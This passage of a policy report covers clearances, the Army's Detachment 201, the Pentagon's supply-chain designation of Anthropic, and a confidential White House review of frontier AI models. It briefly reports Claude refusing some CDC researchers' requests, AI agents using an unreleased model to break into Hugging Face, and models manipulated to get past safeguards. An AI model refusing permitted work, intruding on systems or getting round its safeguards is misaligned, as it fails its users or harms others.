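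Citizenship rules cause further friction because only American citizens can hold a security clearance. The industrial security rule in the eCFR also allows limited access authorisations, which let a foreign citizen see particular classified information, but agencies grant these rarely, to people with unusual skills they urgently need. Liguori could therefore help build a Gemini model in Britain without having any right to learn how an American agency used it.

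If the model then starts misreading a certain kind of radar image on a classified network, the person who understands the fault best may be a Canadian in London. Her cleared American colleague can ask her general questions about how the model handles images, but he cannot show her the image it misread. A repair that would normally take an hour might take days, and she may suspect that she is helping with work she would refuse if she knew what it was.

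### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army tried to bridge these differences by putting technology executives in uniform. The name of the new unit, Detachment 201, refers to the code that a web server returns when it has created something new. On 13 June the Army swore in four part-time reserve officers as lieutenant colonels, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025):

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
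- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer and an adviser to another AI developer, Thinking Machines Lab

The Army said it wanted senior advisers who could help it adopt new technology quickly. Colonel Dave Butler, a spokesman, described a more modest role to Breaking Defense (2025), saying the unit would help with questions such as how to recruit and train technology specialists. According to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*, members must serve at least 112 hours a year, about three working weeks, and can work remotely.

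Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said Detachment 201's first four officers helped the Army send software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, find ways to make munitions faster, and apply methods from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots. When DefenseScoop asked the Army for more about the unit's work, a spokesperson repeated the list in the Army's press release (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Without details of what each officer contributed, outsiders cannot tell whether the executives changed anything or advised on projects that were already going well.

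#### Access to secrets

The Army did not say in either of its announcements about Detachment 201 whether the officers have clearances or what classified information they may see. Army officers normally have to qualify for at least a Secret clearance, but rank alone does not entitle them to see classified information. Sankar may well have already had a clearance through Palantir's government work.

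The Army can sponsor its own officers for clearances, so a commission could help an executive whose company has no classified contract. But it would be a poor way to warn the company about threats. The Army would share classified information with Bosworth, for example, because his reserve duties required it, and he could not use it to protect Meta's servers without permission from someone with authority over it.

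Familiarity between officers and executives could be more useful, as it was at the telephone companies' joint centre with the government. An Army cyber officer who has worked with the chief technology officer of a large internet company will at least know whom to call.

#### Conflicts of interest

All four executives had financial links to companies with a stake in military spending. Palantir already had a $759 million Army contract for AI, OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony, and Meta had just agreed to pursue military contracts jointly with the weapons maker Anduril. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (Military.com, 2025), the source of these figures, reported that the four would not withdraw from their companies' business with the Pentagon. Steve Warren, an Army spokesman, replied that they would not make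 purchasing decisions and that the Army had no interest in favouring any company.

On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments broke federal law, MeriTalk reported. The group warned that the officers might use nonpublic government information to benefit their employers. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Sankar held Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million.

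By then the Army was describing stricter rules. Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, another spokesman, told DefenseScoop that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They also file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task the members are given. Howard said the law barred them from choosing suppliers.

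These statements are compatible because Howard was describing what members may do as Army officers, while the Military.com article was about what they may do as executives. Sankar can stay out of Palantir matters when he is in uniform and still sell Palantir's software to the Army on other days. The rules therefore prevent the most obvious abuse, an officer steering a contract to his own company. They do less about what he learns while embedded with a unit, such as which of its problems the Army will soon pay someone to solve.

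Strict rules also limit what the executives can offer. Miller said that Sankar could not work on any AI programme in his reserve role but had been very helpful on talent management. The Army could presumably have found a talent adviser who did not help run one of its main AI suppliers.

#### Rank

Some critics objected more to the executives' rank than to the contracts. El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU dirigida por ejecutivos* (2026) reported that career officers usually need 15 to 20 years to become lieutenant colonels, and that two of the four executives forgot to salute the general who congratulated them. Shannon Szukala, a security analyst and Iraq war veteran, wrote that giving executives military rank instead of making them technical advisers devalued career officers' long commitment.

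Miller answered that units respond differently to someone in uniform, and that the executives are deployable and could come under fire. Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a reserve colonel in the Spanish air force, told El País that commanders would have found it hard to deal directly with executives who held junior ranks. He also thought the Army wanted to publicize its cooperation with these companies. The Pentagon could have gotten the same advice from civilians, as it had for years from advisory boards, so publicity seems a likely reason for the uniforms.

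#### The unit by late 2026

The Army added three officers on 10 June 2026: Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet security company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory. It had cut the time needed to commission specialists from more than 18 months to about six, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The announcement lists Weil as OpenAI's former chief product officer, so none of the seven was still an executive at a company known mainly as a frontier AI developer.

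The unit has also lost its main backers in the Army. Defense Daily's *Trump Officially Nominates LaNeve To Be Army Chief* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired General Randy George, the chief of staff who swore in the first four, in 2026. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary who swore in the next three, resigned on 31 August after disagreements with Hegseth. The unit could survive their departures, since Telle has kept to Driscoll's plans for buying equipment, and General Christopher LaNeve, whom President Trump nominated to succeed George, co-hosted the second ceremony. But an executive who joined to build a relationship with the Army's leaders has had to start again with different people.

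### Leaders' ties and staff opinion

Google had close ties to the Pentagon before the Maven dispute. Eric Schmidt, whom the NSA had invited to its secret meeting on mobile devices in 2012, became chair of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2016. He was still on Alphabet's board of directors in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against the company's work on Maven. These ties were not enough to win those employees over, but this is only weak evidence that such ties generally fail to do so, because Schmidt no longer ran the company.

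The 2026 departures from Google are weak evidence about Detachment 201, because none of its officers came from Google. A fair test would compare what employees at Meta or OpenAI thought of military work before and after June 2025. The CSET and RAND surveys ended years too early for that comparison. Palantir's employees would be a poor sample, since most people who join the company already know that it works for the armed forces.

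Some opponents of the deal at Google put their hopes in Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who shared their concerns. Dean had said publicly that mass surveillance violates constitutional protections, and he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner saw him as the campaign's best hope and tried to persuade him over lunch. Dean was well respected by both staff and management, but Google still signed the agreement.

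Closer ties with the military might even widen the gap between leaders and staff. An executive who spends time with generals may come to trust them for good reasons he cannot share, and many Google employees are already tired of being asked to trust their leaders' judgement.

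## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, turned down the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026. Within a week, the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to national security. At Google, by contrast, the objections to military work had come from employees, after their managers had accepted it. Anthropic already had a clearance for secret work, so lack of access cannot explain the break.

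### Anthropic's access before the dispute

As Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

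Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, recounted this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms already barred the two uses that later caused the break.

Lin did not say which people at Anthropic held personal clearances. But at least one senior officer must have had one, because DCSA cannot clear a company unless its senior management official also qualifies for a clearance. Amodei is the obvious candidate for that post, although Anthropic may have given it to someone else. Whether or not he held a clearance, Amodei could take his objections directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

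Anthropic could not see how the military used its product. Claude Gov scored users' requests for risk, but the company had no access to the scores or the requests. Its limits on military use were therefore contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the service that now gives the Pentagon's workforce access to Gemini. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

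Amodei exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, throughout the winter. Their emails were polite, but Michael had little room to compromise after 9 January, when Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI. Both sides were also arguing in public by then. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

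Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that he could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

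### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and officers answer to both, so a supplier should not add rules of its own. A company that sells missiles does not choose their targets. If Anthropic can forbid a lawful use because it disapproves, other suppliers can forbid others, and commanders will have to remember which uses each supplier allows.

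Limits that sound clear can also be hard to apply. Suppose military intelligence officers are tracing a foreign sabotage network inside the United States and want Claude to search the phone records of 20,000 people who may have met the network's members. Pentagon lawyers approve the search, but Anthropic might call it mass surveillance. The officers do not want to argue about the definition while the saboteurs are preparing an attack.

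Michael said this worry came from the negotiations. In a court declaration, he described a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Anthropic apparently meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". If his account is accurate, his objection was reasonable, because a commander under fire cannot wait for a software company to respond.

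Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

### Anthropic's argument

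Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two limits on different grounds.

He argues that the law on mass surveillance has not kept up with AI, so a promise to obey it gives less protection than it seems to. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently, combining them into a picture of each person's life would have taken an impractical number of analysts, but AI can do it automatically for the whole population.

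He does not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and thinks they may prove critical to national defence. He argues that current models make too many mistakes to choose targets unsupervised, and that Anthropic knows its model's faults better than its customers do. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability. He also offered to help it move to another supplier.

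The argument about reliability is easier to defend, because engineers often refuse to certify a product for a job it cannot do safely. On surveillance, Anthropic asked for a stricter rule than Congress has passed. A private company may write such a rule into a contract, but it is fair to ask why its chief executive should settle a question that legislators have left open.

It is harder to see why the Pentagon fought so hard over the wording. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February, according to the radio station WFMD, that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in the short term. The Pentagon was protecting its right to decide, even about uses it had no plans to pursue.

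### The designation

President Trump announced the break on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with a post directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also said that no firm doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

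Taken literally, this meant a company selling boots to the Army could not use Claude to answer customers' emails. The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the wider ban.

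Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and a 2010 law addressing the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. The main justification was a four-page memo, dated 2 March, in which Michael described Anthropic as hostile and said it might disable Claude during a military operation. Two days later, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

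The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude immediately. The Pentagon was slower, and used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws must be filed in different courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

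Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law covers secret sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

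The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. The majority held that FASCSA doesn't require malice, so Hegseth needed only a reasonable concern that Claude might fail when the military depended on it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that Anthropic had acted without bad motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May.

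The majority relied on two incidents, and both look like weak evidence in Lin's account. In the first, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

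The stronger part of the majority's reasoning concerns models in general. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", meaning that nobody can fully predict what it will do. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than the others. Unpredictability therefore does little to explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

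Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed only one win to expose contractors who use Claude to legal risk. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support of Anthropic, arguing that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before it found its reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

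In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic's case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The D.C. Circuit had not issued a decision by early December, so the FASCSA designation remained in force.

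Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading and valued the company at almost $2 trillion, Michael told CNBC that it was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and Amodei had said the military already used Claude for operational planning. Michael may have been referring to the standard commercial terms, but the company had agreed to relax most of those for the Pentagon.

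### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. It could not replace Claude immediately because its models did not yet have the security accreditation required to run on classified systems. This accreditation is separate from a facility clearance and concerns whether a particular system can handle secrets safely, so even an agency that fully trusted OpenAI could have to wait for its software.

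OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, which let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had still kept limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the contract tied these largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, it barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgement over such weapons but does not prohibit them, so this limit was weaker than Anthropic's.

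OpenAI put more emphasis on practical safeguards. It would run the models from the cloud instead of installing them on weapons, keep control of its own safety software, and have cleared engineers work with the Pentagon on the system. Those engineers may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because someone with a clearance and a need to know could notice users asking a model to do something the contract barred. Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov's use in this way, and Google's employees raised the same problem about Gemini two months later.

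The engineers would be in an awkward position, though. An engineer who saw a troubling request could report it to cleared managers but not to the rest of the staff or the public, and she would depend on the Pentagon for continued access. Her presence makes it easier to find out whether the Pentagon is keeping its promises, but OpenAI would still have to be willing to act on what she found.

Many people, including some OpenAI employees, criticised the deal. In a message to his staff, Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said he had written it within hours of the announcements. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed and that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

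On 2 March Altman announced revised wording that barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data it had bought. OpenAI also said that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services under the contract without a further agreement. The clause on bought data addressed the gap in the law that Amodei had described four days earlier.

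The Pentagon accepted a written limit on surveillance from OpenAI in the same week that it designated Anthropic for insisting on one. Officials could say that OpenAI had agreed to the principle of lawful use first, and that its limits mostly restated the law. That difference is real but seems too small to justify treating OpenAI as a partner and Anthropic as a threat. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of a public critic, fits the timing better.

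Anthropic was not among the eight companies that had agreements for classified systems by 1 May, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

### What sharing secrets could have settled

Part of the dispute was over whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Michael's memo warned that the company might switch the model off or change its behaviour. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said in a court declaration that the company cannot access or remotely update a model once the military has installed it. To change Claude, he said, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped the claim.

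Lin called the claim a "core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could easily have cleared up if the Pentagon had raised the concern with it. That conversation would not have required a clearance, since the government later filed the whole record of its decision in open court. The Pentagon staff who tested each version of Claude presumably also knew how it worked, but no one asked them or Anthropic before Hegseth signed the designation.

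A clearance could have helped more with the military operation that an Anthropic executive had questioned. If the Pentagon had briefed a cleared Anthropic officer on Claude's role, the executive would have had less reason to ask another supplier. Michael might then have heard a question directly from Anthropic instead of a second-hand account that sounded like a challenge. But the Pentagon would first have had to decide that the officer had a need to know, and it did not want to encourage questions about operations.

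The two sides could also have tested whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Cleared engineers from both could have run it on realistic classified images and counted how often it mistook a civilian lorry for a missile launcher. A very low error rate might have weakened Amodei's objection, and a high one might have persuaded Hegseth that the limit was sensible. They would still have had to agree on how many mistakes were acceptable and who should decide.

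Sharing classified information with Amodei would have done little to settle the argument over surveillance. Both sides already knew that the government can buy Americans' data without a warrant. Amodei thought the contract should limit this, while the Pentagon thought it was a matter for Congress and the courts. Officials could have shown him classified plans to prove that they had no programme to surveil Americans with such data, but those plans could change, and the next secretary might want such a programme.

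The dispute over authority would have remained even if Amodei had seen every relevant document. He wanted the Pentagon to accept two limits because Anthropic considered them essential, and the Pentagon refused to let a supplier set any. With a clearance, he would have learned more about what the military was doing with Claude but gained no authority over it.

### Contact after the break

Anthropic and the government kept talking, mostly about Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on it before releasing it to anyone outside the company in April. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together, and news outlets reported around that time that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government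 was handling.

In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for 18 days. But Lin wrote on 27 August that the government was "even now" discussing collaboration on Mythos, and on 20 October the former officials cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in the model. The appeals court's ruling in September does not seem to have ended this contact.

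Here a company warned the government, and the warning did not depend on the two sides agreeing about surveillance or weapons. It may become harder for the government to warn Anthropic. The designation doesn't in itself cancel Anthropic's facility clearance, but a company keeps one only while it needs access to classified information. If Anthropic loses its remaining classified work, DCSA could end the clearance. An agency that discovered a plot to steal Claude might then have nobody at the company it was allowed to tell.

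## The White House's confidential review of advanced AI models

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on what their newest models meant for computer security. The companies understood the danger better than the staff did because they had built and tested the models. This reversed the roles of the 2010 firmware briefing, where officials had the secret information and executives came to listen.

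The briefings covered the risk to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic was still withholding its Mythos Preview model from the public, and OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.4-Cyber, its model for security work, in tiers.

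The committee aide who described the briefings did not explain why they were classified. A company's own test results are not normally classified, because the government does not own them. The classified part may have been government information, such as intelligence about Chinese copying. If so, the companies' presenters would have needed clearances or one-day read-ins to discuss it.

Lawmakers reacted more visibly to another briefing, which covered ways to carry out a school shooting or a bombing using models that people had manipulated to bypass their safeguards. Representative August Pfluger told reporters afterwards that what he had seen was "very scary" and that AI needed guardrails. Committee staff could not have told reporters about something equally alarming if they had heard it in a classified session.

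### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on 2 June. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, officials had considered a government review of up to 90 days for new models, but the order allows up to 30.

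Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models perform advanced cyber tasks, and choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot determine on its own whether its model is covered.

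The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model before releasing it. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the White House text, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have the model from 1 September, two months before the public. The banks could use it in October to find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals could use it to find the same flaws.

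The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models, but Mondaq's article warns that taking part in the review may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The export controls on two Anthropic models that same month gave other developers a reason to take this risk seriously.

The order has no provision on security clearances. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can decide how much each company learns. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical start-up without a clearance, submits a model and the NSA designates it. Larkfield's engineers need to know which attacks the model managed to carry out so they can train it to refuse them. If the detailed results are classified, nobody at Larkfield may see them. The NSA could write an unclassified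 summary, but if it disclosed only that the model could attack industrial equipment, the engineers still wouldn't know which attacks to address.

A large company could send cleared engineers to read the full results. Clearances could therefore give big developers an advantage in the review, even if the government never makes clearances a condition of taking part.

The NSA is a sensible choice to run the tests, because few organisations know as much about breaking into computers. But it is part of the Pentagon, which still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk. The NSA's director therefore decides on the models of a company that is suing the Pentagon. The order calls for limits on how the government uses and discloses the models it receives, but leaves the details to the agencies.

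### The meeting on 4 August

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official also said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

On Tuesday 4 August, company representatives went to the White House to review the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also took part. The companies sent staff, and no report mentions a chief executive attending.

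Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. Semafor reported that they had not seen the details before the meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they had received a draft and sent back changes. Both could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies that attended relied largely on memory.

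No published account mentions a clearance requirement for attending or for reading the framework. The reported details suggest that the framework was not classified. Officials banned photographs, which they would hardly need to do in a room for classified reading, where personal phones are not allowed. They also sent companies a draft for ordinary comment, which they could not have done with a classified document. They seem to have kept the framework confidential by limiting who saw it.

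Inviting people is quicker than vetting them, but the government learns little about those who accept. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in November an affair with a woman whom American intelligence officials had reportedly concluded was a Chinese intelligence asset. There is no report that Huang attended the meetings or that anyone leaked the framework. But clearance investigators look for this kind of relationship, which a guest list does not reveal.

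### What the framework is said to contain

The table compares the order with what people familiar with the framework told reporters, mostly as Nolan collected it.

| | The June order | Reports of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration run the review |
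| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with a model as close to launch-ready as possible |
| Handling | Protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property | High-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on use by employees |

Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer could therefore know the three criteria and still be unable to tell whether its model met them. The framework may refer to the NSA's classified threshold for this, but outsiders cannot check.

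The limits on employees may be the most important part. AI companies often use a new model internally for months before they sell it, and earlier regulatory proposals mostly ignored this. If the framework restricts a developer's staff during the review, it reduces the chance that one of them misuses or steals the model. But it would also stop engineers from using their best tool for up to a month, which could discourage companies from volunteering.

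Asking for nearly finished models also lets reviewers test something close to what customers will get, but it does little about dangers during development. OpenAI agents using an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July, and the final framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios.

### GPT-5.6

Officials were reviewing models before the framework existed. They worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, Forlini reported. Semafor expected the framework to resemble these earlier reviews.

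The public could see when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 but not what officials had asked the company to do. Suppose officials had found that the model could break into a common type of hospital software. OpenAI could reasonably have responded to a real danger by training the model to refuse such requests, delaying the release until the software's maker issued a fix, or releasing the model to hospitals first. But it might have taken the same steps because of a badly designed test, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

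The order's trusted partner system could make staggered releases routine. A hospital left off the list of partners would then have to wait for a new model, perhaps without learning why, while its competitors used it to repair their systems.

It is also unclear how willingly OpenAI cooperated in July. Officials may have convinced it of a danger, or it may have wanted to avoid export controls like those on Anthropic's models, which returned to the market only after Anthropic had worked with the government on their security. Anthropic could have challenged those controls because they were a formal decision, but when a company changes its plans after a private conversation, there may be no decision to challenge.

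### Objections to the secrecy

Some of the strongest complaints came from companies that were not invited. Semafor reported that they might stay out of the review because they don't know enough about it. Joining would mean handing over their most valuable product under terms they had never read but their larger competitors had helped revise.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely excluded from the August preview. Forlini reported that some smaller companies attended, but that does not help those that were absent. Larger companies can also better afford lawyers and security staff to work out what officials want.

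The effect on open models is less clear. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the review exempts these models. That spares their developers a month's delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A bank may want a model that officials have reviewed, while a start-up may care more about price. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

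The exemption also means the review does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, such as those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. A voluntary American review probably could not have covered them anyway, because their developers would have had little reason to submit them.

Other critics objected that nobody outside government and the industry could check the review. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, compared the review to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

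*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government, and argued that more open discussion would help the United States keep its lead over China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants less regulation of technology, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to oversee the technology in public.

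Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, but they have kept the whole framework confidential. They have not given a public reason, and the White House did not respond when Semafor asked for one.

There are good reasons to keep parts of the review secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. Companies would also share less if the review exposed their trade secrets.

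These reasons for secrecy apply to the tests and to each company's files, but not to the basic procedure, such as who runs a review, what a company must hand over and how it can dispute a result. The security clearance system already publishes the thirteen guidelines that adjudicators use while keeping applicants' answers private. The White House could likewise publish its review procedure and keep its tests classified.

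The White House had not made its framework for testing AI models public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know. By then, access to the trusted partner programme was what The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but people outside the administration did not know how the programme worked.

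### British testers and other allies

America's allies have a similar problem. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

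The order does not forbid such sharing. But if the British institute counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the order would withhold its model from British testers for up to 30 days while American officials examined it. If the institute does not count, it might have to wait until the public release and lose the chance to report a problem while the developer could still fix it in private.

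The US government might reasonably want to finish its own review before a model goes abroad, since every additional copy is another target for thieves. But Britain would have to accept the delay without seeing the test results behind it, much as a company executive has to accept a warning without seeing the evidence. The two governments already share a lot of intelligence, so they could probably share these results too, if the US wanted to.

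### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Company and government teams increasingly use AI to search for flaws, and may find the same flaw several times while missing others. Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate the searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute fixes.

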